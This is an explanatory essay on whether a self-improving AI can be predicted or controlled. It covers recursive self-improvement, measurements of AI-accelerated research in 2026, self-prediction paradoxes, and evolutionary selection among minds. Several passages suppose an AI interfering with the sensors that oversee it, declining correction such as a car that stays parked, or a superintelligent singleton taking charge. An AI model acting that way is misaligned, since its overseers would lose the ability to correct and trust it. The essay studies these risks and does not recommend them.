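# Predictability and controllability of a self-improving intelligence

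## What does it mean to predict or control a self-improving intelligence?

A self-improving intelligence is a mind or an AI system that changes itself, or builds its successor, to become more capable. People have always done this a little through study and practice. An AI system could do far more, because engineers or the system itself can copy and rewrite its parts in ways not yet possible with a brain. This raises the questions of whether anyone can predict what such a mind will become and whether anyone can steer it while it changes. These questions apply to both the mind itself and an overseer, meaning any person, institution or system that tries to predict and correct it from outside.

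These questions are nearly as old as the computer. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that learning machines might develop unforeseen strategies at speeds that would baffle their programmers. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Humanity would then need to invent nothing more, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under ..." (quoted in Scribner (2026), *What "RSI" means*). In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added that we can no longer predict the future by extrapolation once minds smarter than ours shape events. Later writers sharpened this idea into Vinge's principle, the claim that one cannot foresee the exact actions of an agent smarter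 than oneself in the domain where it is smarter.

Good's proviso is easy to overlook. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, ends his quotation of the passage just before it. Yet the proviso contains most of the difficulty. Good hoped the machine would explain how to control it, and did not claim to know how himself. The machine's explanation would help only people who already had some reason to trust it.

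### What a system changes when it improves itself

The shallowest way for an agent built on a language model to change itself is to add to its knowledge, by saving notes and worked examples to consult later. The rest of the agent stays the same. A deeper change is to the weights, the numbers in which a neural network holds what it has learned. Developers normally change weights by training, but a preprint of November 2026 by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own with the training tools switched off. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

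The prompts, tools and workflows that turn the model into a working agent are ordinary code, and a good coding agent can edit all of them. The last part is the improvement procedure, which the system uses to decide what to change and whether to keep the change.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, show why the last of these matters most. Take a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. It might add a line to its own instructions that requires tests before submission, and then it works differently but learns as before. It might instead change the rule that selects which past attempts it trains on, so that corrected examples of missed tests turn up more often, and then it learns differently. Or it might replace the procedure that revises such rules, swapping a simple adjustment based on failure counts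 for a search over several candidate rules, and use the new procedure from then on. Pu and colleagues reserve the name recursive self-improvement for a process that goes as far as this. In slightly simplified notation, one cycle of it runs:

*h*′ = *A*(*B*, *h*, *E*)

(*B*′, *U*′) = *U*(*B*, *h*′, *F*)

Here *h* is the policy that governs how the system does its tasks, and *A* is the learning process that updates it from new experience *E*. *B* is the system's standing choices about how to learn, such as which data to use and which objective to pursue. *U* is the procedure that revises those choices based on feedback *F*, and the primes mark what the system keeps for the next cycle. The recursion is in the second line, where *U* produces its own replacement. Components are classified by what they do, regardless of where they are stored. For example, a sentence in a prompt belongs to *h* if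 it directs the work and to *B* if it directs the learning.

Used loosely, recursive self-improvement means only that each improved version makes the next improvement. In The Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compares it to asking an AI for a better child, then asking that child for its own child, and so on. He also asks who decides what "better" means. He points out that if each generation is allowed to refine the definition, descendants a few generations later could differ greatly from their ancestors.

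A system can rewrite itself repeatedly without achieving recursive self-improvement, which for Yampolskiy requires the system to get better at improving itself. Buying more memory would not qualify, but engineering a faster type of memory would. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection without becoming more capable. Yampolskiy also imagines running a program that optimises other programs for speed on its own code. It gains perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. In the experiment by Fan and Liu's group, every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

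The word "self" is also puzzling, because if successive rewrites replace most of the code, it is unclear what has improved. Yampolskiy raised this question in 2015, and Salvaggio (2026) raised it again in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An overseer can mostly leave it open and ask whether anyone can foresee and correct what a successor does, where a successor is the later version that a mind turns into or builds.

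### How fine a prediction has to be

Suppose a passenger in a strange city asks a taxi driver to take her to the airport. She cannot predict the next turn, so she has no action prediction. She might put 70% on the driver taking the motorway, which is a probability distribution over actions, and she could check over many rides whether her percentages are accurate. She is nearly certain that she will reach the airport, which is an outcome prediction. She is probably most certain that the taxi will not drive on the pavement, a general property of the ride that holds on any sensible route.

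She becomes more confident as the question gets coarser, though she has learned nothing about the streets. An exact forecast of every action would also answer all the coarser questions, given enough knowledge of the world around those actions, but answering the coarser questions doesn't require an exact forecast. So even if a proof shows that nobody can foresee a mind's exact actions, somebody might still be able to foresee where it will end up, or that it will stay within its limits.

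Coarse predictions can still be difficult. A passenger who predicts that a driver will reach the airport assumes that the driver knows the way and means to go there. Self-improvement makes the first assumption safer but may undermine the second. Predicting that a system will stay within its limits is also difficult when the prediction must hold for every successor as well, because it then covers an indefinite number of actions and a single exception refutes it.

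### Control, with and without foresight

Control means being able to bring a system to a chosen state or keep it within chosen limits, and to correct it when it leaves them. This can take little foresight. A household thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without any forecast of the weather or of who will open a window. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which engineers call feedback control. Prediction is also possible without control, as when astronomers calculate the time of an eclipse a century ahead but have no way to change it.

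An overseer therefore may not need to predict a mind to control it, and even perfect prediction may not give them control. But the thermostat works only because its sensor is accurate, its heater is strong enough for the coldest night, and the room cools slowly enough for the heater to catch up. Each of these conditions is doubtful when the system being controlled is an intelligence that changes quickly and might interfere with the sensor.

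A self-improving mind may have access to its own workings that no outsider has, but its prediction of itself is part of the process it is predicting. An outside overseer avoids this circularity but usually sees less. A self-improving mind is also, in a sense, the overseer of its own successor. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the economist Joshua Gans's point that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces the same control problem that people faced with the first AI.

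Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control that a user might have over a machine that understands more than they do. His example is a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under **explicit** control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes the command almost literally.
- Under **implicit** control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
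- Under **aligned** control it works out that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under **delegated** control it does not wait for a command. It stops at the gym, having concluded that the passenger could do with a workout.

With each step down the list, the result depends less on what the person says and more on the machine's model of the person. Yampolskiy concludes that people can either keep control or give it to an AI, but that neither option gives them both control and safety. People may give contradictory or malicious orders if they stay in charge, and they would be powerless against a machine that was in charge of them.

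That conclusion depends on the standard he sets. He chooses the worst case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, and holds that partial safety does not count when human extinction is at stake. He grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. The four kinds also omit part of the definition of control, which includes whether the passenger can correct the car afterwards. Even under delegation, she keeps a good deal of control if she can say "not the gym, drive on" and the car drives on, but she has lost it if the car stays parked, even for good reasons.

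Steerability is the degree to which a system's behaviour changes in the intended way when someone instructs, trains or corrects it, and experiments can measure it. Pu and colleagues use two related terms. Human control requires practical means to inspect, redirect, interrupt or correct a system, and corrigibility is whether the system cooperates with authorised correction or resists it. Authorisation matters because a system that obeys whoever is typing is highly steerable, but as Yampolskiy remarks, if a random user can control an AI, its owner does not.

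### How far the loop has closed

At the end of 2026, AI systems do a substantial share of the work of building AI systems, and people still direct it. By Anthropic's own ratings in September, its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's research and development work and collaborated on 90%, as Scribner reported. OpenAI published task-level figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October, its agents' estimated unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by task, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

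The ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports what OpenAI's researchers told the company about its two latest flagship models. Those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last long.

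The best outside evidence on whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a composite of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

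Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. OpenAI's measure of its own progress shows a much smaller change. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's frontier has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of a similar index. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates from late 2024 onwards, though the two comparisons use different baselines.

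Even a true doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself. Each gain would have to speed up the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it, and one faster year with people in the loop cannot establish this. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models improved about twice as fast. Some of that gap must come from timing, since the strongest model is recent and the benchmark trend covers a year, and some may come from flattering self-reports. AI may also be speeding up work that does not limit progress. However, METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the coming year. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of published experiments, finds that systems can keep useful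 changes and in limited settings improve how they produce later ones, but that no study yet establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio stresses that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, did not agree with the company on everything. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown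 Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

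## Can a mind predict its own future?

A mind with full access to its own workings would not have to rely on what a company agrees to disclose, as an outside assessor does. But philosophers and physicists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century that such a mind still could not predict its own future perfectly, even if it knew everything about itself and never miscalculated. Their arguments apply to both people and machines. They assume only that the mind is part of the physical world, so that its predictions are events with effects.

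In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle. Determinism is the thesis that the laws of physics and the state of the universe at one time fix its state at every later time. If determinism is true, such an intellect could calculate the whole future. This becomes difficult when the intellect is part of the universe it is predicting.

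### The paradox of predictability

Picture a box with a green lamp and a red lamp. Someone enters a prediction of which lamp will light, and the wiring lights the other one. The box is a counterpredictive device, a machine that does the opposite of any prediction it receives about itself. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if Laplace's intellect had to deal with such a box. Four premises produce the puzzle:

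1. The universe is deterministic.
2. A predictor inside the universe knows the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past time, and can calculate anything that follows from them.
3. The universe also contains a counterpredictive device.
4. The predictor has to give the device its prediction before the device acts.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the predictor will predict the lamp correctly, but premises 3 and 4 imply that it will predict incorrectly. If *P* is the lamp it predicts and *A* is the lamp that lights, the wiring ensures that *A* = not-*P*, while a correct prediction requires *A* = *P*. Together these give *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution.

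Premise 3 is hard to doubt, since anyone can write the device as a few lines of code. The device runs on ordinary deterministic physics, so it is consistent with premise 1. Premise 4 is just a rule of the game. This leaves premise 2 as the one to reject, and the natural conclusion is that no predictor inside a universe with such devices can predict everything in it.

This result is compatible with determinism. Suppose the predictor enters "red" by default whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. Then the green lamp will light, and an outside observer who doesn't interfere could work this out well in advance. The predictor could work it out too, but it still can't enter the right answer, because entering "green" would light the red lamp.

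Ismael gives two reasons why premise 2 fails. The first is that a predictor inside the universe can't know that its list of past events is complete. However long the list is, something missing from it might still arrive from far away and change the result. The second is interference, meaning that the prediction is one of the causes of what it predicts.

When a mind can't predict its own future, the reason seems to be almost entirely that the prediction interferes with the outcome. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, the engineer Alexandros Syrakos (2024) describes a toy universe that consists of a row of falling dominoes and a heavy block. In one slot the block props up the last domino, and in the other it leaves the domino free to fall. The player knows everything about this universe, so missing information can't explain a wrong prediction. But the player has to signal "it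 will fall" by putting the block in the slot that props the domino up, and "it will stand" by putting it in the other, so every signal is wrong. Described without the word "prediction", the player's task is either to prop the domino up and have it fall, or to leave it free and have it stand.

Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to falsify the prediction. He would like people to have free will that physics does not determine, but he does not think the paradox supports this. He is right that the paradox reveals nothing strange about determinism.

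But the result matters more for a mind that forecasts itself than his dominoes suggest. Such a mind receives its own predictions unless it takes steps to prevent this, so premise 4 holds by default. It also acts on them. Few minds set out to defy every forecast, but most will defy the ones they dislike. For example, someone who foresees that she will burn out by spring might take a holiday and avoid it. A self-improving mind that foresaw a flaw in its next version would presumably fix it. Its forecasts of its own faults would then tend to be wrong, which would be a sign that it was working well.

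*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Michael Scriven, 1965) gives an older version of the argument, in which nobody announces a prediction. It considers a person who chooses rationally among several options but cares more about proving a certain predictor wrong than about which option she gets. She knows all the predictor's data and has time to work out what follows from them. If the data implied that she would take a given option, she would work this out too and take another. So the data either imply a false prediction or don't imply which option she will take.

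This proof is weaker than it looks. The data may well imply what she will do, because an outside observer could derive it even if the predictor cannot do so without her doing the same calculation. Ismael also points out that the result in Scriven's version depends on who finishes calculating first. Speed doesn't matter when the predictor has to reveal its prediction, because no amount of computing power lets it get ahead of a device that waits for its answer.

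### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, proves in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part II* that no physical computer is predictable to itself. His proof does not need a separate gadget, like the lamp box, to thwart the prediction.

His definitions are very broad and place no conditions on how a computer works or how long it takes. A question is any function that assigns an answer to each possible history of the universe. A computer is anything with a range of possible inputs and outputs, where each output consists of a question and an answer to it. One computer is predictable to another if, for every yes-or-no question about the first computer's answer, the second has some input that guarantees a correct reply in every history where it receives that input.

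Now suppose some computer is predictable to itself. Let *α* be the answer it gives, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and consider only histories *u* in which it is answering a yes-or-no question. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Define a question *f* that has the value 1 when *α*(*u*) = 0, and the value 0 when *α*(*u*) = 1. In words, *f* asks "Is the answer you are about to give 'no'?"
2. By this definition, *f*(*u*) = NOT *α*(*u*).
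3. The computer is predictable to itself, and *f* is a question about its own answer. So it has some input that guarantees a correct reply, which means that *α*(*u*) = *f*(*u*) in every history with that input.
4. At least one history contains that input, because the definition only counts inputs that the computer can actually receive. In that history *α*(*u*) = NOT *α*(*u*), which is impossible.

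Suppose we ask a computer, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" To be correct, it would have to give the opposite of whatever answer it gives. If it answers "yes", it has not answered "no", so "yes" is false. If it answers "no", it has done what it predicted it would not do, so "no" is false as well.

The result holds no matter how intelligent the mind is. Wolpert stresses in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I* that his theorems do not depend on chaos or quantum randomness, and that they cover infinitely fast computers and computers that include human beings. They hold even if someone puts the correct answer in the input beforehand.

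The result is also very narrow. The proof produces one question, which Wolpert constructs so that the computer cannot answer it correctly, and a single failure is enough to count as unpredictability. The proof does not imply that the computer would do badly on the questions people care about. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends the theorem to devices that observe or remember as well as those that predict. For every such device there is some yes-or-no question that it cannot reliably answer, but for any given question there is some possible device that does answer it. Wolpert accepts that these limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people want answers to particular questions and rarely to all of them.

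The mind could rely on an outsider to predict what it cannot predict about itself, but the two could not do this for each other. Wolpert also proves that no two computers can each be predictable to the other, provided that every input of one can occur together with every input of the other. The same is true of a ring of any size, in which each computer predicts the next and the last predicts the first. At most one member of such a group can predict all the rest. Wolpert calls it a "god computer", though he warns against reading much into the name.

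Wolpert draws a parallel conclusion about control. No device can infallibly set whatever characteristic of the outside world we choose to whatever value we want. The theorem concerns a *general-purpose* controller. It leaves open whether more limited controllers can succeed, such as a thermostat or an institution that wants to keep an AI system within a few chosen limits.

### Lloyd on deciding and simulating

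People sometimes don't know what they will decide until they have thought it through. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) argues that the same must be true of any mind that reasons step by step. He calls anything that takes in a problem and settles it a "decider".

Part of Lloyd's case rests on the halting problem, the result that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Syrakos objects to a similar comparison by the philosopher Gijsbers, arguing that the state of a deterministic system after a million steps is perfectly predictable in principle and that the difficulty arises only for questions about an unlimited future. Real decisions have deadlines, and Lloyd anticipates this with a second argument, in which every decider has a time limit *T* and giving no answer by then counts as "no".

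Suppose all the deciders are numbered, *f*(*d*, *k*) is the verdict of decider *d* on problem *k*, and some general method can compute *f* within time *T*. Then one could build a new decider *g* that takes a number *k*, uses the method to compute *f*(*k*, *k*), and gives the opposite verdict. Since *g* also works within the time limit, it is one of the deciders and has its own number. When *g* is given that number as its problem, its verdict is *f*(*g*, *g*) by definition, but NOT *f*(*g*, *g*) by construction. This is a contradiction, so any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider that simulates itself, and concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

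The words "general" and "sometimes" limit what follows from the proof. A method that has to work on every decider must do at least as much work as the decider, but a person with regular habits is easy to predict. Lloyd goes further than his proof when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must do at least that much work, and he supplies the best counterexample himself. For years he and his wife went to lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu at length, feel that anything was possible, and order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order because she had watched him do it many times. She didn't have to simulate his brain, and her prediction took far less effort than his decision.

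Ismael has a different objection, and thinks the amount of computation required is irrelevant. If a mind found a quick way to simulate its own decision, it would know the result before deciding and could choose something else in response. A faster computer would not help, since each result becomes another consideration in the decision it was supposed to predict.

She is right that interference is enough to rule out a guaranteed self-prediction. But Lloyd's point covers a case that hers does not, in which the mind doesn't want to depart from the forecast and only wants to know it early. If the decision depends on long reasoning with no pattern that allows a shortcut, the mind may finish the forecast only when it reaches the decision. This is probably the usual situation for an intelligence working out how to redesign itself.

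### Which predictions survive

All of these arguments concern exact predictions that reach the mind in question. Relax either condition and a good deal becomes possible.

The simplest remedy is to hide the prediction from the mind it is about. Scriven grants that "secret predictions are still predictions", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made the same reply to people who infer from the paradox that human choices are unpredictable. Another agent can write down what you will do and keep it in a sealed envelope until you have acted, so that you never see the forecast in time to defy it. The exception is Scriven's chooser, who knows the predictor's data and can work out the prediction from it.

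An outside predictor can hide a forecast from a mind more easily than the mind can hide one from itself. Still, a person can write a letter to her future self and forget what it said, and a program can store a forecast in a file that its later processes never open. Such hidden forecasts are a fair way to test how well a mind knows itself. They are less useful for steering, because a mind has to read the forecast to correct its course, and reading it may make it false.

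Coarse predictions are harder to defy than precise ones. Even the lamp box can't falsify the forecast that either the red or the green lamp will light. Scriven observes that the less a prediction specifies, the more confident the predictor can be. If a chooser has a hundred options, one can be fairly sure that she will not take number 37, but she can still take it if she hears this forecast and cares enough about being contrary. Only a forecast that holds for every option she has is completely safe. In practice, a coarse forecast also holds when she has no wish to defy it, and this covers most of what people want to know about each other. For example, a taxi driver who hears that he will stay off the pavement still stays off it.

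A single act cannot refute a forecast of 70%, but Scriven argues that a chooser can still defy a forecast of how often she will act in a certain way. If the forecast is that she will pick from the first half of the options *r*% of the time, she can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. This fails when *r* = 50, because the forecast then comes true. To defeat every announced frequency, she needs a different rule, such as never picking from the first half if the forecast is 50% or more, and always doing so if it is less.

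The gap in the recipe is an example of something general. Suppose 60% of voters favour a candidate, but each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50% makes half a percent of the electorate desert her. If *p* is the published forecast, her actual share is

*f*(*p*) = 60 − 0.5(*p* − 50)

If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 55%, but a pollster who solves *p* = *f*(*p*) and publishes the answer, about 56.7%, will be right. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the public reacts continuously, meaning that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the result. The graph of a continuous reaction from 0 to 100 must somewhere meet the line where forecast and result are equal. The lamp box has no such point because it jumps from one lamp to the other.

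A mind determined to defeat forecasts can do so if it reacts to them abruptly enough. But if a mind only adjusts smoothly to forecasts, at least one forecast will still hold once it is known. Finding that forecast can be hard, because the predictor has to know how the mind would react to forecasts that nobody has made yet.

Decisions are the last and most familiar kind of self-prediction that can survive interference. Ismael imagines asking a machine a different question, which is what answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be correct, so it can choose freely. She thinks decisions work the same way. "I am going to be sick" is an ordinary prediction, whereas "I am going for a walk" comes true largely because the speaker has predicted it. A prediction's effect on the outcome ruins some forecasts, but it makes this kind reliable.

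A mind can therefore know part of its future by deciding it. How much it can know this way depends on how reliably it carries out its decisions. Ismael notes that her decision to raise her hand a second from now is highly effective, but her decisions about when to get up tomorrow or how much to exercise this month are less so. The longer the time between decision and action, the more a person has to rely on their later self to follow through. A mind that rewrites itself in that time has to rely on a successor, which it must trust as well as predict.

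### Discoveries and values that do not exist yet

Suppose a mind is not contrary at all and keeps its forecasts sealed. Karl Popper had a separate reason to think that part of its future would stay hidden. He gave it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his attack on theories that claim to predict the course of history, and the argument is short:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
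2. No scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge.
3. Therefore no scientific method can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends on the second premise. The informal reason for that premise is that nobody can know today what we will only discover tomorrow. Anyone who predicted a discovery in full would have to state it and have grounds for believing it, and so would already have made it. Popper also held that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific means.

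Popper's argument applies fairly directly to self-improvement. If a mind could write out in full the insight that will make its successor smarter, it would already have that insight. But the argument covers ideas, not resources. An engineer can describe next year's faster chip in complete detail without having the chip, and a mind could foresee precisely what it will do with ten times the memory without being able to do it yet. The argument therefore applies less when improvement comes mainly from more hardware or longer training.

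Some features of a discovery can be predicted without knowing its content. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev predicted an unknown element below aluminium in his periodic table, along with its approximate weight and density, and a French chemist found it (gallium) four years later. The rate of progress can be predictable too. Epoch AI estimates that the best AI models gain about 14 points a year on its index, and this estimate doesn't require knowing which ideas will produce the next 14 points. Trends like this can break, and Popper would have said that nothing guarantees them. Still, an overseer who knows the likely speed and field of the next advance knows a good deal, even if the advance itself will be a surprise.

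An outsider can sometimes predict what a mind will learn. A teacher, for example, can predict quite accurately what a student will learn next month because the teacher already knows it. Popper's argument is strongest for a mind at the frontier of knowledge, because nobody else already knows what it will learn next. A self-improving mind that had passed everyone else would be in that position.

The philosopher L. A. Paul makes a related claim about values. In her view, some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child, and she also uses the example of becoming a vampire. Before such a transformative experience, people cannot know what it will be like, so they cannot work out how much they will value the life that follows. They can't rely on their present preferences either,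 because the experience may replace them.

She could, however, ask other people. Surveys show how parents in general come to feel, and a friend who knows her well might make a decent guess about her in particular. Paul answers that a person who decides purely on such evidence has given up on judging from her own point of view. That may be a serious loss for someone choosing how to live, but the source of the evidence hardly matters for prediction. So Paul's argument applies mainly to predictions made by imagination. It becomes more worrying when there are no earlier cases, as when a mind is the first to acquire some new faculty, because imagination may then be all that the mind has.

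### Whether more intelligence helps

As a mind becomes more intelligent, it gets better at predicting most things, but not necessarily itself, because it also becomes more complicated.

Syrakos explains the difficulty by comparing self-prediction with weather forecasting. A weather computer divides the atmosphere into large volumes and uses bits to represent the temperature and wind speed in each, rather than representing every molecule of air. A computer that tried to predict its own complete future state would have to hold in its present memory a representation of its future memory, which would in turn contain a representation of a still later memory, and there isn't enough room. It cannot even represent its present self atom by atom, because each bit of storage consists of many atoms. Adding memory increases both the capacity and the amount that must be represented.

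A mind can predict parts of its future without a full copy of itself if it leaves out details, as forecasters do. To predict that it will finish a task by Friday, it needs only a model of the parts that matter for that question, and this model may be small. More intelligence could well help, since finding simple models of complicated things is a large part of intelligence. Nobody has proved whether this skill grows faster or slower than the complexity of the mind that has it.

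In 2017, Sebastian Benthall argued that an agent can improve its predictions only so far by modifying itself. He treated the agent as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with beliefs about the world and revises them as evidence comes in. Better reasoning lets the agent learn more from the evidence it has but doesn't supply the evidence it lacks. Benthall used this to argue against the idea that an AI could quickly become superintelligent by rewriting its own code, and concluded that people should worry more about who has access to data. A critic could reply that a clever agent will also be good at collecting data, for instance by running experiments, although experiments in the outside world take time.

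Self-prediction is an odd case for Benthall's account, because a mind that can inspect its own code already has much of the relevant data. But it lacks data about the situations it will meet and about versions of itself that do not exist yet, and a long-range forecast of a self-improving mind depends most on these two things.

It is much easier for a mind to predict an earlier version of itself than a later one. A successor with its predecessor's complete code and more computing power could run the predecessor and see what it does. If the successor can predict the predecessor in Wolpert's full sense, his theorem on pairs of computers implies that the predecessor cannot predict the successor in that sense. The theorem requires that every input of one computer can occur together with every input of the other, which is doubtful when one builds the other and decides how it starts out. Wolpert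 says that related impossibility results hold without this condition.

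## Can a mind that evolved take charge of its own evolution?

A mind that cannot fully predict its successor may still shape it, because it builds that successor. Humans are the closest existing example. Natural selection produced them without a plan, and they now choose their schooling, their medicines and sometimes their embryos for reasons of their own. But over many generations, a lineage exists alongside others whose members also make choices, and some of those lineages will leave more descendants. A mind could therefore make every decision about itself well and still have little influence over what minds are like a thousand generations later.

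### Selection and design

A mind that changes itself by design picks changes that it expects to achieve a goal, whereas selection needs no goal. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that are together sufficient for selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble the ones they came from, and different variants reproduce at different rates. None of these conditions requires genes, so ideas and software can meet them too.

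In 1970 George Price, a self-taught population geneticist, published an equation that keeps the two processes apart. Let *z* be how much of some trait an individual has, *w* the number of descendants it leaves, and *d* the average difference in the trait between the individual and its descendants. If *Z* and *W* are the population averages of *z* and *w*, then

*W* × Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × *d*)

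The covariance measures selection, and is negative if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave fewer descendants. The expected value, E, covers changes between parent and offspring, including copying mistakes and, for a self-improving intelligence, everything it redesigns on purpose. So a mind can succeed in giving its successor more of the trait, and the population average can still fall because minds without the trait multiply faster.

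In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) uses web browsers to show how selection works outside biology. Although engineers designed every browser feature, Microsoft did not plan for Internet Explorer to lose its users, or for its replacement to run on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

Humans have taken over part of their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and that people control the breeding of the livestock. People in rich countries have also largely escaped the high birth and death rates that inspired Darwin's theory. But selection continues even when families are smaller. If parents pass on the wish for many children, through genes or upbringing, people who have it will become more common, even though everyone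 freely decides how many children to have.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined minds that run as software and can copy themselves quickly. Such a mind might find it cheaper to hire a specialised module for arithmetic than to do its own, and later to hire others for language or planning. Each step is voluntary and pays for itself. If this continues, the result might be a very productive network of modules with no conscious minds left in it.

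In his other scenario the minds survive but lose most of what they enjoy. Art, play and long conversations with friends take time and resources. Some of these habits may have spread among humans because they displayed health or intelligence, and they would lose that advantage if there were easier ways to check for those traits. Minds that dropped the habits would then grow faster than the rest.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) starts from the opposite observation, that human values came from harsh competition for scarce resources. This is a fair reason not to assume that competition destroys everything good. But it shows only that our values were advantageous in the conditions our ancestors faced. Those conditions no longer hold for the minds in Bostrom's scenarios, which can copy themselves and outsource their own faculties.

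If the traits we value put people at an evolutionary disadvantage, those who choose to keep them will become a smaller part of the population, so individual restraint will not preserve the traits. Bostrom proposes changing the incentives, for example by taxing those who abandon the traits. This requires an authority that can impose the rule on everyone and remain more powerful than anyone it governs. He calls such an arrangement a singleton, and *The Future of Darwinism* quotes his definition: "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It could be a world government or a superintelligent machine. *What is a Singleton?* adds the possibility of a moral code that everyone accepts and that is enforced through its own rule that followers favour one another.

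### Two lineages

A small calculation shows how much coordination this takes. Suppose that one lineage, the keepers, spends some of its resources on preserving its values and grows 10% a period. Another lineage, the expanders, spends nothing on this and grows 12%. The expanders start with 1% of all resources. After *n* periods, the ratio of their holdings to the keepers' is

(1/99) × (1.12/1.10)ⁿ

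The expanders hold about 6% after 100 periods, 50% after 255 and about 69% after 300. If a period is a human generation of 25 years, they take more than 6,000 years to reach 50%. If a period is one week, the time between software updates, they take about five years.

Suppose the keepers can enforce a 10% growth limit. A levy of about 1.8% of the expanders' holdings each period would be enough. The table shows what happens when the limit works perfectly and when it has a flaw.

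| Case | Expanders' share after 100 periods | After 300 periods | Periods until they hold half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5.8% | 69% | 255 |
| Limit binds every expander | 1% | 1% | never |
| Limit binds every expander, but enforcing it cuts the keepers' growth to 9.5% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 1,009 |
| Limit binds all but one in a hundred expanders | 1.1% | 3.1% | 510 |

A limit that catches 99% of the expanders only doubles the time they need to reach half of all resources, because the evaders still compound at the full rate from their tiny base. Enforcement also has to start early, since the keepers can easily impose a levy on a lineage with 1% of resources, but probably not on one with 69%.

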